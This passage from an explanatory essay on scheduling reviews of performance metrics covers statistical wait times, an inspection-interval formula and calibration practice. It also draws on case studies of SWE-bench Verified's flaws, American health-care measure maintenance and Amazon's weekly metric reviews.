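An output can also stay flat because the control is working, as with the thermostat. If staff make more calls because a competitor has cut its prices, steady renewals may mean that the calls are keeping customers who would otherwise have left. The manager therefore has to know why the number of calls rose. If the company can afford it, a better test is to make the extra calls to a random half of its customers and compare the two halves' renewals.

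Comparing the two charts offers some protection against gaming. If staff make ten-second calls to reach 90, the input will rise, but those calls won't persuade customers to renew. The manager would notice the flat output, but couldn't tell from the charts alone whether the calls had become too short or there were no more customers to win over. If staff can also manipulate the output, for example by counting a one-month extension as a renewal, both charts can rise without any improvement in customer retention.

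### A test with a hidden ceiling

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of how well AI models write software, and its history shows that a metric can stop being useful well before scores reach 100%. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, August 2024) presented it as a repair of an older test, SWE-bench. Each problem is a real fault from one of twelve public software projects. The model gets the code and a description of the fault, and must write a fix that passes tests the model can't see.

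Many problems in the older benchmark were unfair because their descriptions were vague or the hidden tests rejected good solutions. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the problems, had three people check each one, and kept 500. Its model GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the old one.

Scores then rose quickly, but the gains slowed. When OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* on 23 February 2026, the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. A manager who applied the British checks would have seen scores levelling off with almost 20 points still to gain. Reeves and colleagues suggest that when a measure doesn't change despite clear room for improvement, the incentive is too small for the work involved. Here the incentives were enormous, but most of the apparent room for improvement did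 not exist.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests covered features that weren't in the description.

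Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the set. If a model could solve none of them fairly, a fair score could be at most 83.6%, and the best score was already within three points of that. The faults had been there since 2024, but they mattered little when GPT-4o was failing two-thirds of the problems, because most of the ones it failed were sound. A model that scores 80.9% fails only about 96 problems, and up to 82 of those could be faulty.

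The benchmark had also decayed. Its problems and solutions were public, and models learn from public text. OpenAI had warned of this in 2024 and became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned an option that was missing from the problem description but appeared in the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to fifteen turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Solving 31 problems adds 6.2 points to a score, so memory could in principle have raised a model's score by as much as the best score had risen in six months.

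OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the test during training, and it stopped reporting them. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning had revealed fewer and milder signs of memorisation. OpenAI was not a neutral judge, because it competes with the other companies whose models the benchmark ranked, but its evidence counted against its own models too. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of AI models, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

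Epoch AI had earlier been confident that only 5–10% of the problems were faulty, partly because the projects' maintainers had accepted every original fix and three people had checked each problem. Those were sensible reasons, but a maintainer's approval shows only that one fix works, not that the test accepts every working fix. The reviewers found the extra faults by reading the problems that a strong model kept failing. Nobody could have done this in 2024 because no such model existed yet.

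## How to set the date of the next review

The earliest sensible date for the next review depends on how long it takes to collect enough data to distinguish a real effect from noise. The latest depends on how much harm would result from acting on a failed metric, which people may do for months if the review is late. A manager can estimate both dates in a few minutes, though one of the numbers is usually a guess.

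### The earliest date

Suppose the helpdesk manager wants to know whether extra follow-up calls have raised contract renewals. Let σ be the standard deviation of weekly renewals in normal times, and δ the smallest rise that would matter to the company. The manager compares average weekly renewals over the n weeks before the extra calls began with the average over the n weeks after.

If the weeks are independent, each average has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 times that. When the real rise is δ, the measured rise scatters around δ, and on a bell curve four-fifths of results lie above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the middle. To detect a real rise four times out of five, the manager therefore needs δ to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations of the difference:

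δ = 2.8 × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Medical researchers use the same rule of thumb to decide how many patients a trial needs. With weekly data and δ equal to σ, the manager needs 16 weeks on each side of the change. Looking early is not much use, because after only four weeks on each side, a real effect of that size would reach significance about 29% of the time.

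If weekly renewals have an average moving range of 2, their standard deviation is about 1.8. The manager then needs about 13 weeks of data on each side to detect two extra renewals a week, and 50 to detect one. Because halving δ always quadruples the number of weeks needed, it is worth settling δ before discussing dates. If nobody would act differently on learning of one extra renewal a week, δ should be higher than one.

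A long history shortens the wait after the change. When the two periods differ in length, the condition becomes

1/n_before + 1/n_after = δ²/(8σ²)

If δ equals σ and there is a full year of earlier data, about ten weeks after the change are enough. At least eight weeks are needed, however much earlier data there is.

Delayed effects, correlation between weeks and seasonality also lengthen the wait. If an effect takes two months to appear, the count of weeks should start two months after the change. If good weeks tend to follow good weeks, each new figure adds less information. A correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring weeks nearly doubles the number of weeks needed, from 16 to about 30. Seasonal figures should be compared with the same months of the previous year or, better, with figures for customers who did not get the extra calls.

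Reporting the same data monthly doesn't change the wait. An average of four weeks has half the noise of a single week, so the manager needs four monthly figures instead of 16 weekly ones. But if the monthly figures have a standard deviation as large as δ, the wait is 16 months.

### The latest date

A metric can fail without anyone noticing, just as a hospital's standby generator can break down and go unnoticed until the mains supply fails. Engineers therefore have to test the generator from time to time. Frequent inspections are expensive, but infrequent ones leave a failed system undiscovered for longer (Kaio and Osaki, 1988).

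Let c be the cost of one review, λ the average number of times a year that a metric of this kind fails, and L the yearly cost of acting on it after it has failed. If the company reviews the metric every T years, the reviews cost c/T a year. A failure can happen at any point between two reviews, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval and costs LT/2. The total cost per year is then about

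c/T + λLT/2

A longer interval makes the reviews cheaper and the failures more expensive. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + λL/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(λL))

Suppose a review takes 5 person-days, a metric fails once every two years on average (λ = 0.5), and a failed metric wastes 40 person-days a year by sending help to the wrong places. Then 2c/(λL) is 10/20, and T is 0.71 years, or about eight and a half months. These are the yearly costs in person-days for some other intervals:

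| Months between reviews | Reviews | Acting on a failed metric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| 6 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| 8.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 12 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

In this example, any review interval between six months and a year costs at most 6% more than the best interval, so a company can round the date to suit its budget cycle. Reviewing every quarter costs about 60% more than the best interval.

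Nakagawa derives the same formula in *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*. The derivation builds on a model by Barlow and colleagues that Kaio and Osaki call the most famous in the field. Nakagawa points out that the formula has the same form as the classic rule for how often to reorder stock, with the cost of an order replacing c and the cost of holding goods replacing L.

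The formula is an approximation that works when a metric is unlikely to fail within one interval. The chapter also gives exact equations. For the helpdesk's numbers, the best interval is 8.0 months if the company wants to minimise its costs up to the first failure it discovers. It is 9.7 months if the company replaces each failed metric at once, at no cost, and wants to minimise its costs per year. If each replacement takes 10 person-days, the second interval rises to about 10.5 months. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about λ.

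### Guessing the failure rate

Few organisations know how often their metrics fail. One with good records can estimate the failure rate, λ, by dividing the number of failures it has found by the total years of use across all its metrics. If it has used twenty metrics for three years each and found twelve failures, λ is 12/60, or 0.2 a year, and the best interval in the example rises to about thirteen months. The estimate will be too low if nobody looked hard for failures.

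Because of the square root, a bad guess raises the total cost fairly little. If the true rate is 0.5 and the manager guesses 2, the interval is half its best length. If the manager guesses 0.125, it is twice its best length. In the simple model, either error puts the total cost only 25% above the minimum. The same holds for L, which is often as hard to estimate as λ.

A manager with no idea could start with a range of once a year to once in five years. With the other numbers unchanged, that gives review intervals of six to thirteen months. This range is wide, but it rules out both monthly and five-yearly reviews.

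### When the earliest date falls after the latest

Suppose a company runs a satisfaction survey once a month, and the smallest change that matters is as large as the survey's monthly noise. The effect of a decision won't be clear for 16 months, but the company should review the metric after eight and a half months.

It should still hold that review, but limit it to checking whether the figures are honest, whether outside circumstances have changed and whether anyone has used the survey to decide anything. None of these checks requires 16 months of data. It should set a second date for judging the decision's effect, and should not drop the metric because the line is flat at eight and a half months.

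The company can also move the two dates. If it has three years of earlier surveys, it needs only a little over ten months of new ones to see the effect. Surveying more customers reduces sampling noise. The company can schedule the review later if it keeps the survey out of bonuses and large decisions until it knows more. If that cuts L from 40 person-days a year to 10, the best interval doubles to 17 months, by which time the effect should be visible.

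If none of this is possible, the company can't find out in time whether decisions based on the metric are working. It should then look for a metric that responds faster, or admit that it is relying on judgement.

### Learning the interval from results

Laboratories have a similar problem with scales and thermometers, which can drift out of tolerance without any visible sign. They therefore calibrate these instruments by comparing each one with a more reliable standard. Two international bodies, ILAC for laboratory accreditation and OIML for legal metrology, publish joint advice on how often to do this.

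The simplest method in ILAC and OIML's *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007) is the "staircase". The laboratory lengthens the next interval if the instrument's error is within, for example, 80% of the maximum allowed, and shortens it if the error exceeds the maximum. The current edition, also available in Spanish as ILAC and OIML's *Directrices para la determinación de intervalos de recalibración de instrumentos de medición* (2022), keeps the method but lets the laboratory choose the percentage. It adds that laboratories should calibrate new equipment more often to find out how it behaves, and it advises against fixed intervals unless a standard specifies one.

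A company could do the same with a metric by lengthening the interval by a third after each pass and halving it after each failure. If the metric passes its first review at six months, the second comes eight months later. If it passes again, the third comes nearly eleven months after that. If it fails the third, the fourth comes a little over five months later.

With these steps, the interval tends to settle where the metric passes about 71% of its reviews. For a metric that fails every two years on average, that is 8.3 months, which is very close to the formula's answer and doesn't require knowing λ. The match is partly coincidence. If the metric failed only once every eight years, the staircase would drift towards 33 months, while the formula gives 17. Setting a maximum interval prevents this. ILAC and OIML also warn against extending intervals too far, because a laboratory that finds a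 fault too late may have to withdraw large numbers of certificates.

Laboratories aim for a much higher pass rate than 71%. NIST's *Good Measurement Practice for Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals* (2019), a guide from the US standards institute, sets a reliability target of 99% for components that contribute more than a quarter of a measurement's uncertainty, and 95% for less important ones. To find a metric sound at 95% of its reviews when λ is 0.5, the company would have to review it about every five weeks, which would take 49 person-days a year. That is more than the 40 it would lose by acting on a failed metric all year, so a company that finds nearly all its metrics in good order is probably reviewing them too often or not checking them properly.

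NIST's rules about paperwork carry over better. A laboratory can't write "as needed" as its interval. It may write that it calibrates every year and may extend the interval based on documented evidence, but never beyond five years. NIST also lists lack of money and loss of competent staff as inadequate reasons for changing an interval. Companies sometimes postpone reviews for a similar reason, because everyone is busy.

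The analogy fails when people gain from a metric. A thermometer that has passed five checks in a row is probably stable, but a metric with a bonus attached may have passed five reviews because staff have learned what the reviewers check. In that case, the staircase would give the metric its longest interval just when it needs a closer look.

There is another difference. A laboratory can compare its kilogram with a better kilogram, but a company seldom has a better measure of its goal, so its reviews will miss some failures. Suppose each review has a chance q of catching a metric that has already failed. A failure then lasts on average for T(1/q − 1/2) years, and the best interval is

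T = √(c / (λL(1/q − 1/2)))

When q is 1, this is the original formula. When q is 0.5, the interval falls from eight and a half months to just under five. The formula assumes that a second review has a fresh chance of finding what the first one missed. If staff inflate the figures and every review relies on them, q is close to zero and no interval is short enough. The company should pay for independent evidence, such as a sample of recorded calls, before it pays for extra reviews.

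It also helps if staff don't know which weeks the sample will cover. The training centres in the American job programme could time their closures because they knew when the financial year ended. A company can announce the review date and still sample calls from randomly chosen weeks.

### Does pressure matter more than time?

The obvious objection to all these dates is that metrics decay because of pressure, not time. A metric may stay informative for decades if nobody cares about it, but can become misleading within a quarter if a large bonus depends on it. Kentucky's reading scores became inflated within two years.

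The objection is right about λ. The formula assumes a constant failure rate, which doesn't suit a metric whose stakes change. Nakagawa's chapter includes a more flexible version by Keller, in which the interval depends on the failure rate at the time. If a new bonus raises the rate from 0.5 to 2 a year, the best interval drops from eight and a half months to just over four. The bonus probably also makes mistakes more expensive, and if L doubles as well, the interval falls to three months.

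Keller's version also covers parts that fail more often as they age. In one of the chapter's examples, where the average part lasts about 443 units of time, the best first inspection is after 206 units, and the next three follow at intervals of 102, 85 and 75. This schedule could suit a metric that staff gradually learn to game, because early reviews would find little and later ones would need to come faster. The staircase, by contrast, lengthens the interval after a run of passes.

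In another of ILAC and OIML's methods, laboratories can measure wear directly by fitting an instrument with a timer and calibrating it after a set number of hours of use, whatever the date. A company could likewise review a metric after paying a certain sum in bonuses based on it, or after managers have used it to make twenty decisions. ILAC and OIML mention that users may interfere with the timers, and a manager who dislikes reviews could presumably undercount decisions.

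None of this is a reason to abandon the calendar. A company seldom knows the current failure rate, and if it sets a date in January, it can't allow for a bonus that someone introduces in March. A better answer is to keep the date and add triggers, which are events that bring the review forward. Three of them cover most of the ways in which metrics fail:

- **Higher stakes.** Someone attaches pay, a ranking or a budget to the metric, or raises the amount. The review should come before the change if possible, because afterwards it is harder to find out how well the metric tracked the goal without the reward.
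- **A sudden jump.** The figure moves outside its control limits, in either direction, and nobody can explain why. An unexplained improvement deserves as much suspicion as an unexplained decline.
- **New evidence.** Research, a change in the law or a change in what customers want weakens the connection between the metric and the goal.

Triggers can also raise false alarms. A single weekly metric will seldom cross its control limits by chance, but a company with twenty of them should expect a false alarm about every four months. It can limit the extra work by starting with a quick check and doing a full review only if the check finds something. ILAC and OIML describe the same arrangement for instruments, with a portable "black box" that tests a few critical parameters every day. They warn that the instrument may be failing on a parameter the box doesn't test.

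A company that relied on triggers alone would miss slow decay. When helpdesks' scores rise slowly towards 98% over five years, or customers gradually move from the telephone to web chat, no single event prompts a review. Triggers also depend on somebody noticing the event and wanting to act on it, and the person best placed to notice is often the one whose results look good. A calendar date prompts a review even when nobody speaks up.

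### How American health care sets its dates

The National Quality Forum, a US organisation that endorses measures of health care quality, held reviews on a schedule and also when certain events triggered them. Its *Consensus Standards Maintenance and Endorsement Cycle Process* (2013) covered more than 600 measures, recommended practices and types of serious incident.

Every year, the organisation responsible for a measure, its steward, had to confirm that the specifications were unchanged or explain what had changed. Every three years, a committee judged the measure against the Forum's current criteria and against competing measures. If the steward didn't comply, the measure lost its endorsement, so the three-year date worked partly as an expiry date. About a third of the measures came up for the three-year review each year, grouped by disease or topic so that a committee could compare, for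 example, all the cancer measures together.

Anyone could also request an ad hoc review at any time by providing evidence that the research behind the measure had changed, that the measure might be causing harm or misleading conclusions, or that the steward had materially changed it. These grounds correspond quite closely to new evidence and the damage caused by gaming, but they did not include higher stakes. An ad hoc review took at least ten weeks, including periods for nominations, comments and appeals.

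When the National Quality Forum consulted on its system for reviewing measures in 2010, Kathryn Coltin of the insurer Harvard Pilgrim Health Care supported the three-year cycle but objected that nothing guaranteed a timely review when new evidence came out between scheduled dates (*Comments on National Voluntary Consensus Standards for Measure Maintenance*). A national task force had changed its advice on breast cancer screening the previous autumn, but the screening measure was in the group due for review by the end of 2011.

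Coltin proposed that stewards state each year whether the evidence still supported their measure, and explain why they hadn't made any change the evidence pointed to. The Forum replied that stewards were already responsible for keeping measures in line with the evidence. Catherine MacLean of WellPoint, another insurer, asked what would happen if the evidence changed and nobody requested a review. The Forum answered that its staff would start one.

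Two measure developers, UnitedHealthcare and Resolution Health, objected to the work of checking every year whether each measure was still relevant, because most would hardly have changed. The American College of Chest Physicians, by contrast, worried that poor measures would stay in use "much longer than they should" while awaiting review.

Coltin seems to have been right that the annual update was the natural place to ask about evidence. Asking a steward one more question each year takes very little effort and doesn't depend on an outsider writing a formal letter. The 2013 rules allowed the Forum to start an ad hoc review on its own when new evidence emerged, but they limited the annual update to the specifications.

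The National Quality Forum's *Maintenance of NQF Endorsement* (2015) kept the three-year review but had committees pay more attention to how much room for improvement remained, how much providers differed, how people used the measure and whether it had unintended consequences. Developers only had to attest that the evidence was current, and the committee had to agree that it had not changed. This process checked better for saturation and gaming but relied more on developers to identify drift.

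The federal government now contracts with Battelle, a research organisation, for this work. Battelle has five committees, according to CMS, which runs Medicare, while the Forum had planned for 22. The five cover costs and stages of care, such as prevention or the treatment of acute illness. Their criteria still include whether a measure is useful in practice. CMS may use a measure without endorsement, so one that fails Battelle's review can remain in a payment programme.

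### Medicare's slow exit for clinicians' measures

For individual clinicians, Medicare withdraws a saturated measure in stages. Its Merit-based Incentive Payment System, or MIPS, adjusts their payments according to a score that depends partly on quality measures, most of which are worth up to 10 points. Healthmonix's *2020 Topped Out MIPS Quality Measures* describes a measure as topped out when the median score is at least 95%. The measure then follows a four-year path:

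1. In the first year, CMS identifies the measure as topped out.
2. From the second year in a row, clinicians can earn no more than 7 points for it, according to the text of the regulation on FindLaw.
3. In the third year, the cap continues.
4. In the fourth year, CMS may remove the measure, after a public consultation.

CMS can propose removing a measure in the next annual round if its average performance is 98 to 100. It can also keep a measure beyond the fourth year if the measure is clinically critical or another policy depends on it, as AdvancedMD, a software company, explains.

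The cap encourages clinicians to move to other measures before the capped one disappears, and gives them time to set up the data collection. A temporary run of high scores won't end a measure, because only consecutive years count. The disadvantage is that clinicians can still earn up to 7 points for a measure that hardly distinguishes between them.

CMS has been making exceptions to the 7-point cap. It lifted the cap for certain topped-out measures in specialties with few measures to choose from, where clinicians could not easily have switched (*2025 QPP Policies Final Rule Fact Sheet*). CMS issued the final rule for 2027 on 4 November 2026. According to MDinteractive (2026), which helps clinicians report their results, the rule designates 77 "core" measures, and most clinicians will have to report at least one of them. The cap will no longer apply to topped-out core measures, so clinicians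 will be able to earn all 10 points on them, depending on their performance against a special benchmark.

That change is defensible if CMS wants to keep the core measures so it can detect worsening care. But it weakens the path, because a clinician who scores close to 100% on a topped-out core measure now has less reason to report a harder measure.

CMS still removes measures that reach the end of the topped-out lifecycle. The 2027 rule removes 20 measures, six of them for this reason. The others include eight that duplicated another measure, three that no longer had a steward, and one with too few users for CMS to set a benchmark. The rule also adds 10 measures, so the total falls from 190 to 180.

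Traditional MIPS now has an end date too. CMS had proposed to end it after 2028 but settled on 2030, and *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule to Accelerate Value-Based Prevention* (Pennic, 2026) also reports that it will be gone by 2031. Most clinicians will then have to choose from sets of measures designed for a specialty or condition.

These removals give a rare but crude estimate of λ. CMS removed 20 of 190 measures in a year, which is about 11%, or 6% without the duplicates. One year is limited evidence, and CMS removes measures for reasons that have little to do with decay, but 0.1 a year is a better starting point for a national health measure than an arbitrary number.

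With that rate, the formula can also be used to check the Forum's three-year cycle. Three years is the best interval if c equals 4.5 × λL, which at a λ of 0.1 means that a review costs 45% of what a failed measure wastes in a year. The British indicator for measuring diabetic patients' blood pressure cost £3.1 million a year. If all of that were waste, three years would be the best interval only if each review cost about £1.4 million, which seems far too much for one measure. Some of the money may have done good, and annual updates and ad hoc reviews should catch some failures earlier. Even so, the three-year cycle probably depends more on how many measures a committee can handle than on how fast measures fail.

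### A sample review entry

A company can record all of this in a short entry when it adopts the metric. Suppose the helpdesk will raise its follow-up calls from 50 to 70 a week on 4 January 2027 and expects the full effect on renewals after about two months. Waiting those two months and then collecting 13 weeks of data makes the earliest review date about 7 June. With the costs in the example above, the best interval ends in mid-September. The company picks a date closer to June because it hasn't used this metric before.

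| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Metric | Follow-up calls made to customers each week |
| Goal | Customers stay because the company has solved their problems |
| Purpose | To decide how many staff hours to spend on follow-up calls |
| Review date | Monday 5 July 2027 |
| Triggers for an earlier review | Anyone ties pay or a ranking to the number of calls; the number leaves its control limits without a planned change; a survey shows that customers leave for reasons that calls can't affect |
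| Owner of the review | The finance manager, with a random sample of recorded calls |
| Result that would end the metric | Renewals have risen by less than 1.4 a week, although the recordings show that staff made the calls properly |
| If nobody holds the review | The target of 70 calls lapses on 2 August 2027, but the helpdesk keeps the count |

The finance manager owns the review because the helpdesk manager may want credit for the calls. The last line gives the target an expiry date and the metric a review date. If someone forgets the review, the target still expires, which ends the pressure on staff without destroying the data.

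The smallest rise that matters is two renewals a week, but the threshold is set lower, at 1.4, to allow for noise. If the true rise were exactly two, noise would push the measured rise below two about half the time, so a threshold of two would often make the company drop a metric that works. With a threshold of 1.4, this would happen about one time in five. A rise of 1.4 is also roughly the smallest that the company can distinguish from noise with 13 weeks of data on each side.

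If the recordings show that the calls lasted ten seconds, the result isn't evidence against follow-up calls themselves. The company would then have to fix the metric, perhaps by counting only calls in which the customer raised a problem, and set a new review date.

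## How companies review and replace their metrics

Few companies set a review date when they adopt a metric. Kennerley and Neely (2002), in *A framework of the factors affecting the evolution of performance measurement systems*, observed that organisations were thinking about what to measure now, with little attention to what they should measure in the future. They interviewed managers in several organisations about how measures changed, and sorted the obstacles into four groups: process, people, systems and culture. For example, a company may have no regular occasion for reviewing its metrics, or nobody with the skill to design better ones. Its software may produce the old figures automatically and make new ones expensive to produce. Staff who are used to being blamed for bad numbers may avoid discussing which numbers to collect.

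Bourne, Mills and colleagues (2000), in *Designing, implementing and updating performance measurement systems*, followed three manufacturing companies and concluded that a company needs specific processes to keep its measures in line with its strategy. They added that measures can also reveal a bad strategy. Suppose a factory tracks delivery times because its managers believe that customers will pay more for speed. If deliveries get faster and customers still won't pay more, that belief was wrong, and the managers should reconsider the strategy before they replace the metric.

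Some obstacles to changing a metric lie outside the company. *The evolution of performance measurement systems in a supply chain* (Hald et al.) studied three connected measurement systems in the hearing-aid industry and found that their development depended partly on who owned the performance information. For instance, a customer can't easily change its definition of a late delivery if the supplier holds the delivery records.

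Case studies can identify obstacles to replacing metrics but can't establish how common they are. Companies end up with too many metrics partly because they drop so few each year. If a company adds 20 metrics a year and drops 5% of those it has, the total eventually levels off at 400, because 5% of 400 is 20. If it drops 20% a year, the total levels off at 100. Adding a metric is also easier to defend than dropping one. After something goes wrong, a manager can point to a metric that would have given warning, but anyone who proposes dropping one risks being blamed for the next surprise.

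### Amazon's Weekly Business Review

Amazon's senior managers go through 400 to 500 metrics in about an hour every Wednesday. Commoncog's *The Amazon Weekly Business Review (WBR)* describes the meeting. Its author, Cedric Chin, learned the practice from Colin Bryar, a former Amazon executive and co-author of *Working Backwards*. The meeting grew out of daily meetings that managers held during the 2000 holiday season to check whether Amazon could ship all the orders it was taking.

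The week runs roughly as follows:

1. After midnight on Sunday, Amazon's systems produce the previous week's figures.
2. On Monday, the person responsible for each metric checks it and investigates anything unusual.
3. On Tuesday, departments hold their own reviews, with more detailed metrics.
4. On Wednesday, the whole leadership meets. Someone from finance usually opens with unfinished questions from the week before, and then each owner presents a graph in turn.

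Most of the graphs show the last six weeks on the left, the last twelve months on the right and the previous year's figures in a fainter line. If a metric shows only routine variation, its owner says "nothing to see here", and everyone looks at it for a second and moves on. Owners have to explain exceptional figures or admit that they don't know the cause yet. Anyone who starts solving a problem on the spot has to take the discussion elsewhere.

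These rules make the meeting possible. At three seconds each, 450 graphs take 22 or 23 minutes, which leaves about two and a half minutes for each of fifteen exceptions. If owners used control charts with the usual limits, they could still expect about one false alarm a week from 450 unchanged processes.

The managers spend most of that discussion on input metrics. They may report an output metric, such as revenue, but they aren't supposed to debate it, because nobody can change it directly. Instead, they look for inputs that drive it, and they drop an input if teams keep pushing it but it no longer affects the output. This is the same test as charting an input alongside its output, and the managers can apply it every week.

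A team that reviews its metrics every week may still need months to see whether a change worked. Chin imagines a team that forecasts in writing that a marketing campaign will affect three output metrics after five months. At five months the team sees nothing, so it waits another two, and then two of the metrics seem to be growing faster. Writing down the forecast is good practice, but extending the deadline weakens it as a test. If the campaign did nothing and the three metrics varied independently, a single check at the 5% level would give at least one false success 14% of the time. Checking again two months later could raise that to as much as 26%.

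In reply to a question on Commoncog's forum, Commoncog's Chin said that Amazon's managers sometimes judge by "feel" that an input drives an output, although they would object to the word and say that they know their customers well. They can also work to raise an input for a few weeks, or neglect it, and see how the output changes. A few weeks may be long enough for a shop with a huge number of orders, because its weekly figures contain relatively little noise, but a helpdesk with 30 renewals a week would need months.

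Amazon's finance department runs the review, certifies the data and may investigate any metric. The company's leaders wanted finance staff to have "no skin in the game" beyond reporting what the data revealed, according to a passage from *Working Backwards* quoted by Commoncog. Finance analysts paid partly in shares do have some stake in the company's results, but they gain nothing from one team's page count. Bryar and Carr also advise companies to assume that any metric will drift unless somebody regularly checks it against a separate measurement. Their example is the number of positive COVID-19 tests in a region, which means little without the number of tests per person, and both keep changing.

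A metric can also leave the Wednesday meeting because its problem has become less urgent. Amazon once had to rebuild its whole online catalogue, which took a day, to change a single price. The managers traced the delay in fixing this to a shortage of software engineers, so Jeff Bezos, the chief executive, had the hiring manager present recruiting figures at the review for months. Chin believes that the number of recruiting metrics fell once the crisis had passed, and the department kept a review of its own. Recruiting was the bottleneck, and the metrics seem to have moved down a level when it no longer was. (Chin places this story in the late 1990s, before the holiday season that supposedly gave rise to the meeting, so somebody's memory has probably blurred the details.)

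Dropping a metric is harder when it has a target attached. Amazon sets many of its targets in an annual plan, and the most senior managers must formally approve any change to it. Chin wondered what happens to a team's performance rating when its target turns out to be wrong. Bryar told him that Amazon didn't punish one such team, but Chin never learned how Amazon adjusted the team's evaluation. He suspects that long-term share grants lessen the effect on staff. A company that pays quarterly bonuses would have to decide how to rate such teams before staff would help it find bad metrics.

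### Four versions of one metric

The team had been trying to improve Amazon's selection of products. According to Commoncog's *Amazon's Category Expansion*, the company was expanding beyond books and wanted customers to find more of what they were looking for. The team's first metric was the number of new detail pages, each a web page describing one item for sale.

Teams added thousands of items. Bryar recalls that the quickest way to add them was to sign up with a distributor, which charges more than the manufacturer, and that teams paid little attention to whether anyone wanted the goods. Sales did not rise as expected, but the cost of holding stock rose, and slow-selling items took up warehouse space that popular ones needed. Bryar didn't blame the category managers, who had done what the company asked.

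Over many weekly meetings, the managers revised the metric three times:

- **Detail page views.** A new page now earned no credit unless customers looked at it. But a team could still get credit for a popular item that it never had in stock.
- **The percentage of views for products in stock.** This removed the credit for empty shelves, but a product could count as in stock even if it would take a long time to arrive.
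- **The percentage of views for products in stock and ready for two-day shipping.** Amazon called this version Fast Track In Stock.

An invented catalogue shows what each change did. It starts with 100 pages and 10,000 views a week. Of those views, 8,000 are of products in stock, including 6,000 of products ready for two-day shipping. Each row after the first gives the four metrics after one action taken on its own.

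| Action | Pages | Views | In stock | Fast Track In Stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10,000 | 80% | 60% |
| Add 100 products that nobody looks at | 200 | 10,000 | 80% | 60% |
| Add a product that gets 2,000 views but is never in stock | 101 | 12,000 | 67% | 50% |
| Restock a product with 1,000 views, with slow delivery | 100 | 10,000 | 90% | 60% |
| Make a stocked product with 1,000 views ready for two-day shipping | 100 | 10,000 | 80% | 70% |
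| Delete five out-of-stock pages with 1,000 views between them | 95 | 9,000 | 89% | 67% |

Adding products that nobody wants doubles the first version of the metric but doesn't change the last. However, as the bottom row shows, a team can raise the last version by deleting products that customers want but can't get, which makes the selection worse. A shop that sold only one product and always had it ready to ship would score 100%.

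Bezos worried that Fast Track In Stock was too narrow. Jeff Wilke, another senior executive, argued that it would lead to improvements across the retail business. They agreed to keep it for a while, and by Bryar and Carr's account Wilke was right. This was a sensible way to settle the argument, but the test would have been clearer if they had also agreed on a date and on the result that would change their minds.

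The final metric weights each product by page views instead of sales, because sales weights would hide a team's mistake when it ran out of a popular product. Suppose two products each get 100 views a week, and one is out of stock. Its sales are zero, so it has no weight in a sales-weighted metric, which would show 100% of demand in stock. Weighted by views, the figure is 50%.

Bryar says the whole process took a little over a year, so although the managers met every week, they changed the definition only about once every four months on average. That is close to the time a smaller company would need to detect a moderate effect. Taro's *Amazon Case Study*, a summary of a lesson by Bryar and Carr, adds that customers' stories sometimes disagreed with the metric because of a flaw in how Amazon measured availability. Amazon had been estimating it from occasional snapshots, and its engineers had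 to build software that tracked it in real time.

Chin presents the case as a Goodhart effect that the weekly review caught early. The page count was probably a poor proxy from the start, so the case is better evidence that Amazon could detect a bad choice of metric than that good metrics wear out. Amazon did not stop counting products altogether. *Working Backwards* gives an example of a company goal to add 500 new products to the musical instruments category of the French site. That goal may be reasonable if the category has so few products that customers leave without finding what they want, but Amazon would need to watch for the same mistake.

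### A contest that ends on a set day

Jack Stack's approach sets a limit on a metric's life before anyone uses it. In 1983, Stack and twelve other managers bought an engine-rebuilding plant in Springfield, Missouri, from International Harvester with $100,000 of their own money and about $8.9 million in loans, so a shortage of cash could have closed the plant. *The Great Game of Business* (1992), which Stack wrote with Bo Burlingham, explains how the company taught all its staff to read its accounts and paid them a bonus from the gains.

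The company gives everyone one critical number to improve, usually for a year. The number is meant to reflect the weakness that most threatens the business. For a company deep in debt, that might be the ratio of debt to equity. Once the debt is under control, late deliveries may matter more, and the company chooses a new number. Companies that follow Stack's method also run MiniGames, improvement contests that usually last two or three months and have a scoreboard and a small prize.

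A helpdesk could run a thirteen-week contest to reduce the number of customers who call back about the same problem. The target and the prize end with the contest, so nobody has to argue that the metric has failed, and its owner doesn't lose face. The company can keep counting repeat calls without rewarding anyone for them.

A short contest also gives staff less time to learn how to game the metric. But they know exactly when it ends, so technicians might leave repeat calls unlogged in the last week until Monday, much as the American training centres timed their closures around the financial year. The company should therefore check the figure again a few months later, which would also show whether the improvement lasted. Thirteen weeks is long enough to detect a moderate improvement, whereas a six-week contest would reliably detect only a large one.

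Stack's staff use the critical number to decide what to work on this year. It doesn't cover everything that managers need to know, and staff also see the full accounts. Using one critical number is therefore compatible with Amazon's use of 400 or more metrics. It is also compatible with Chin's argument that even a simple business has too many causes and effects for a single metric. His own small company reviews 47.

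### Objectives with a review date

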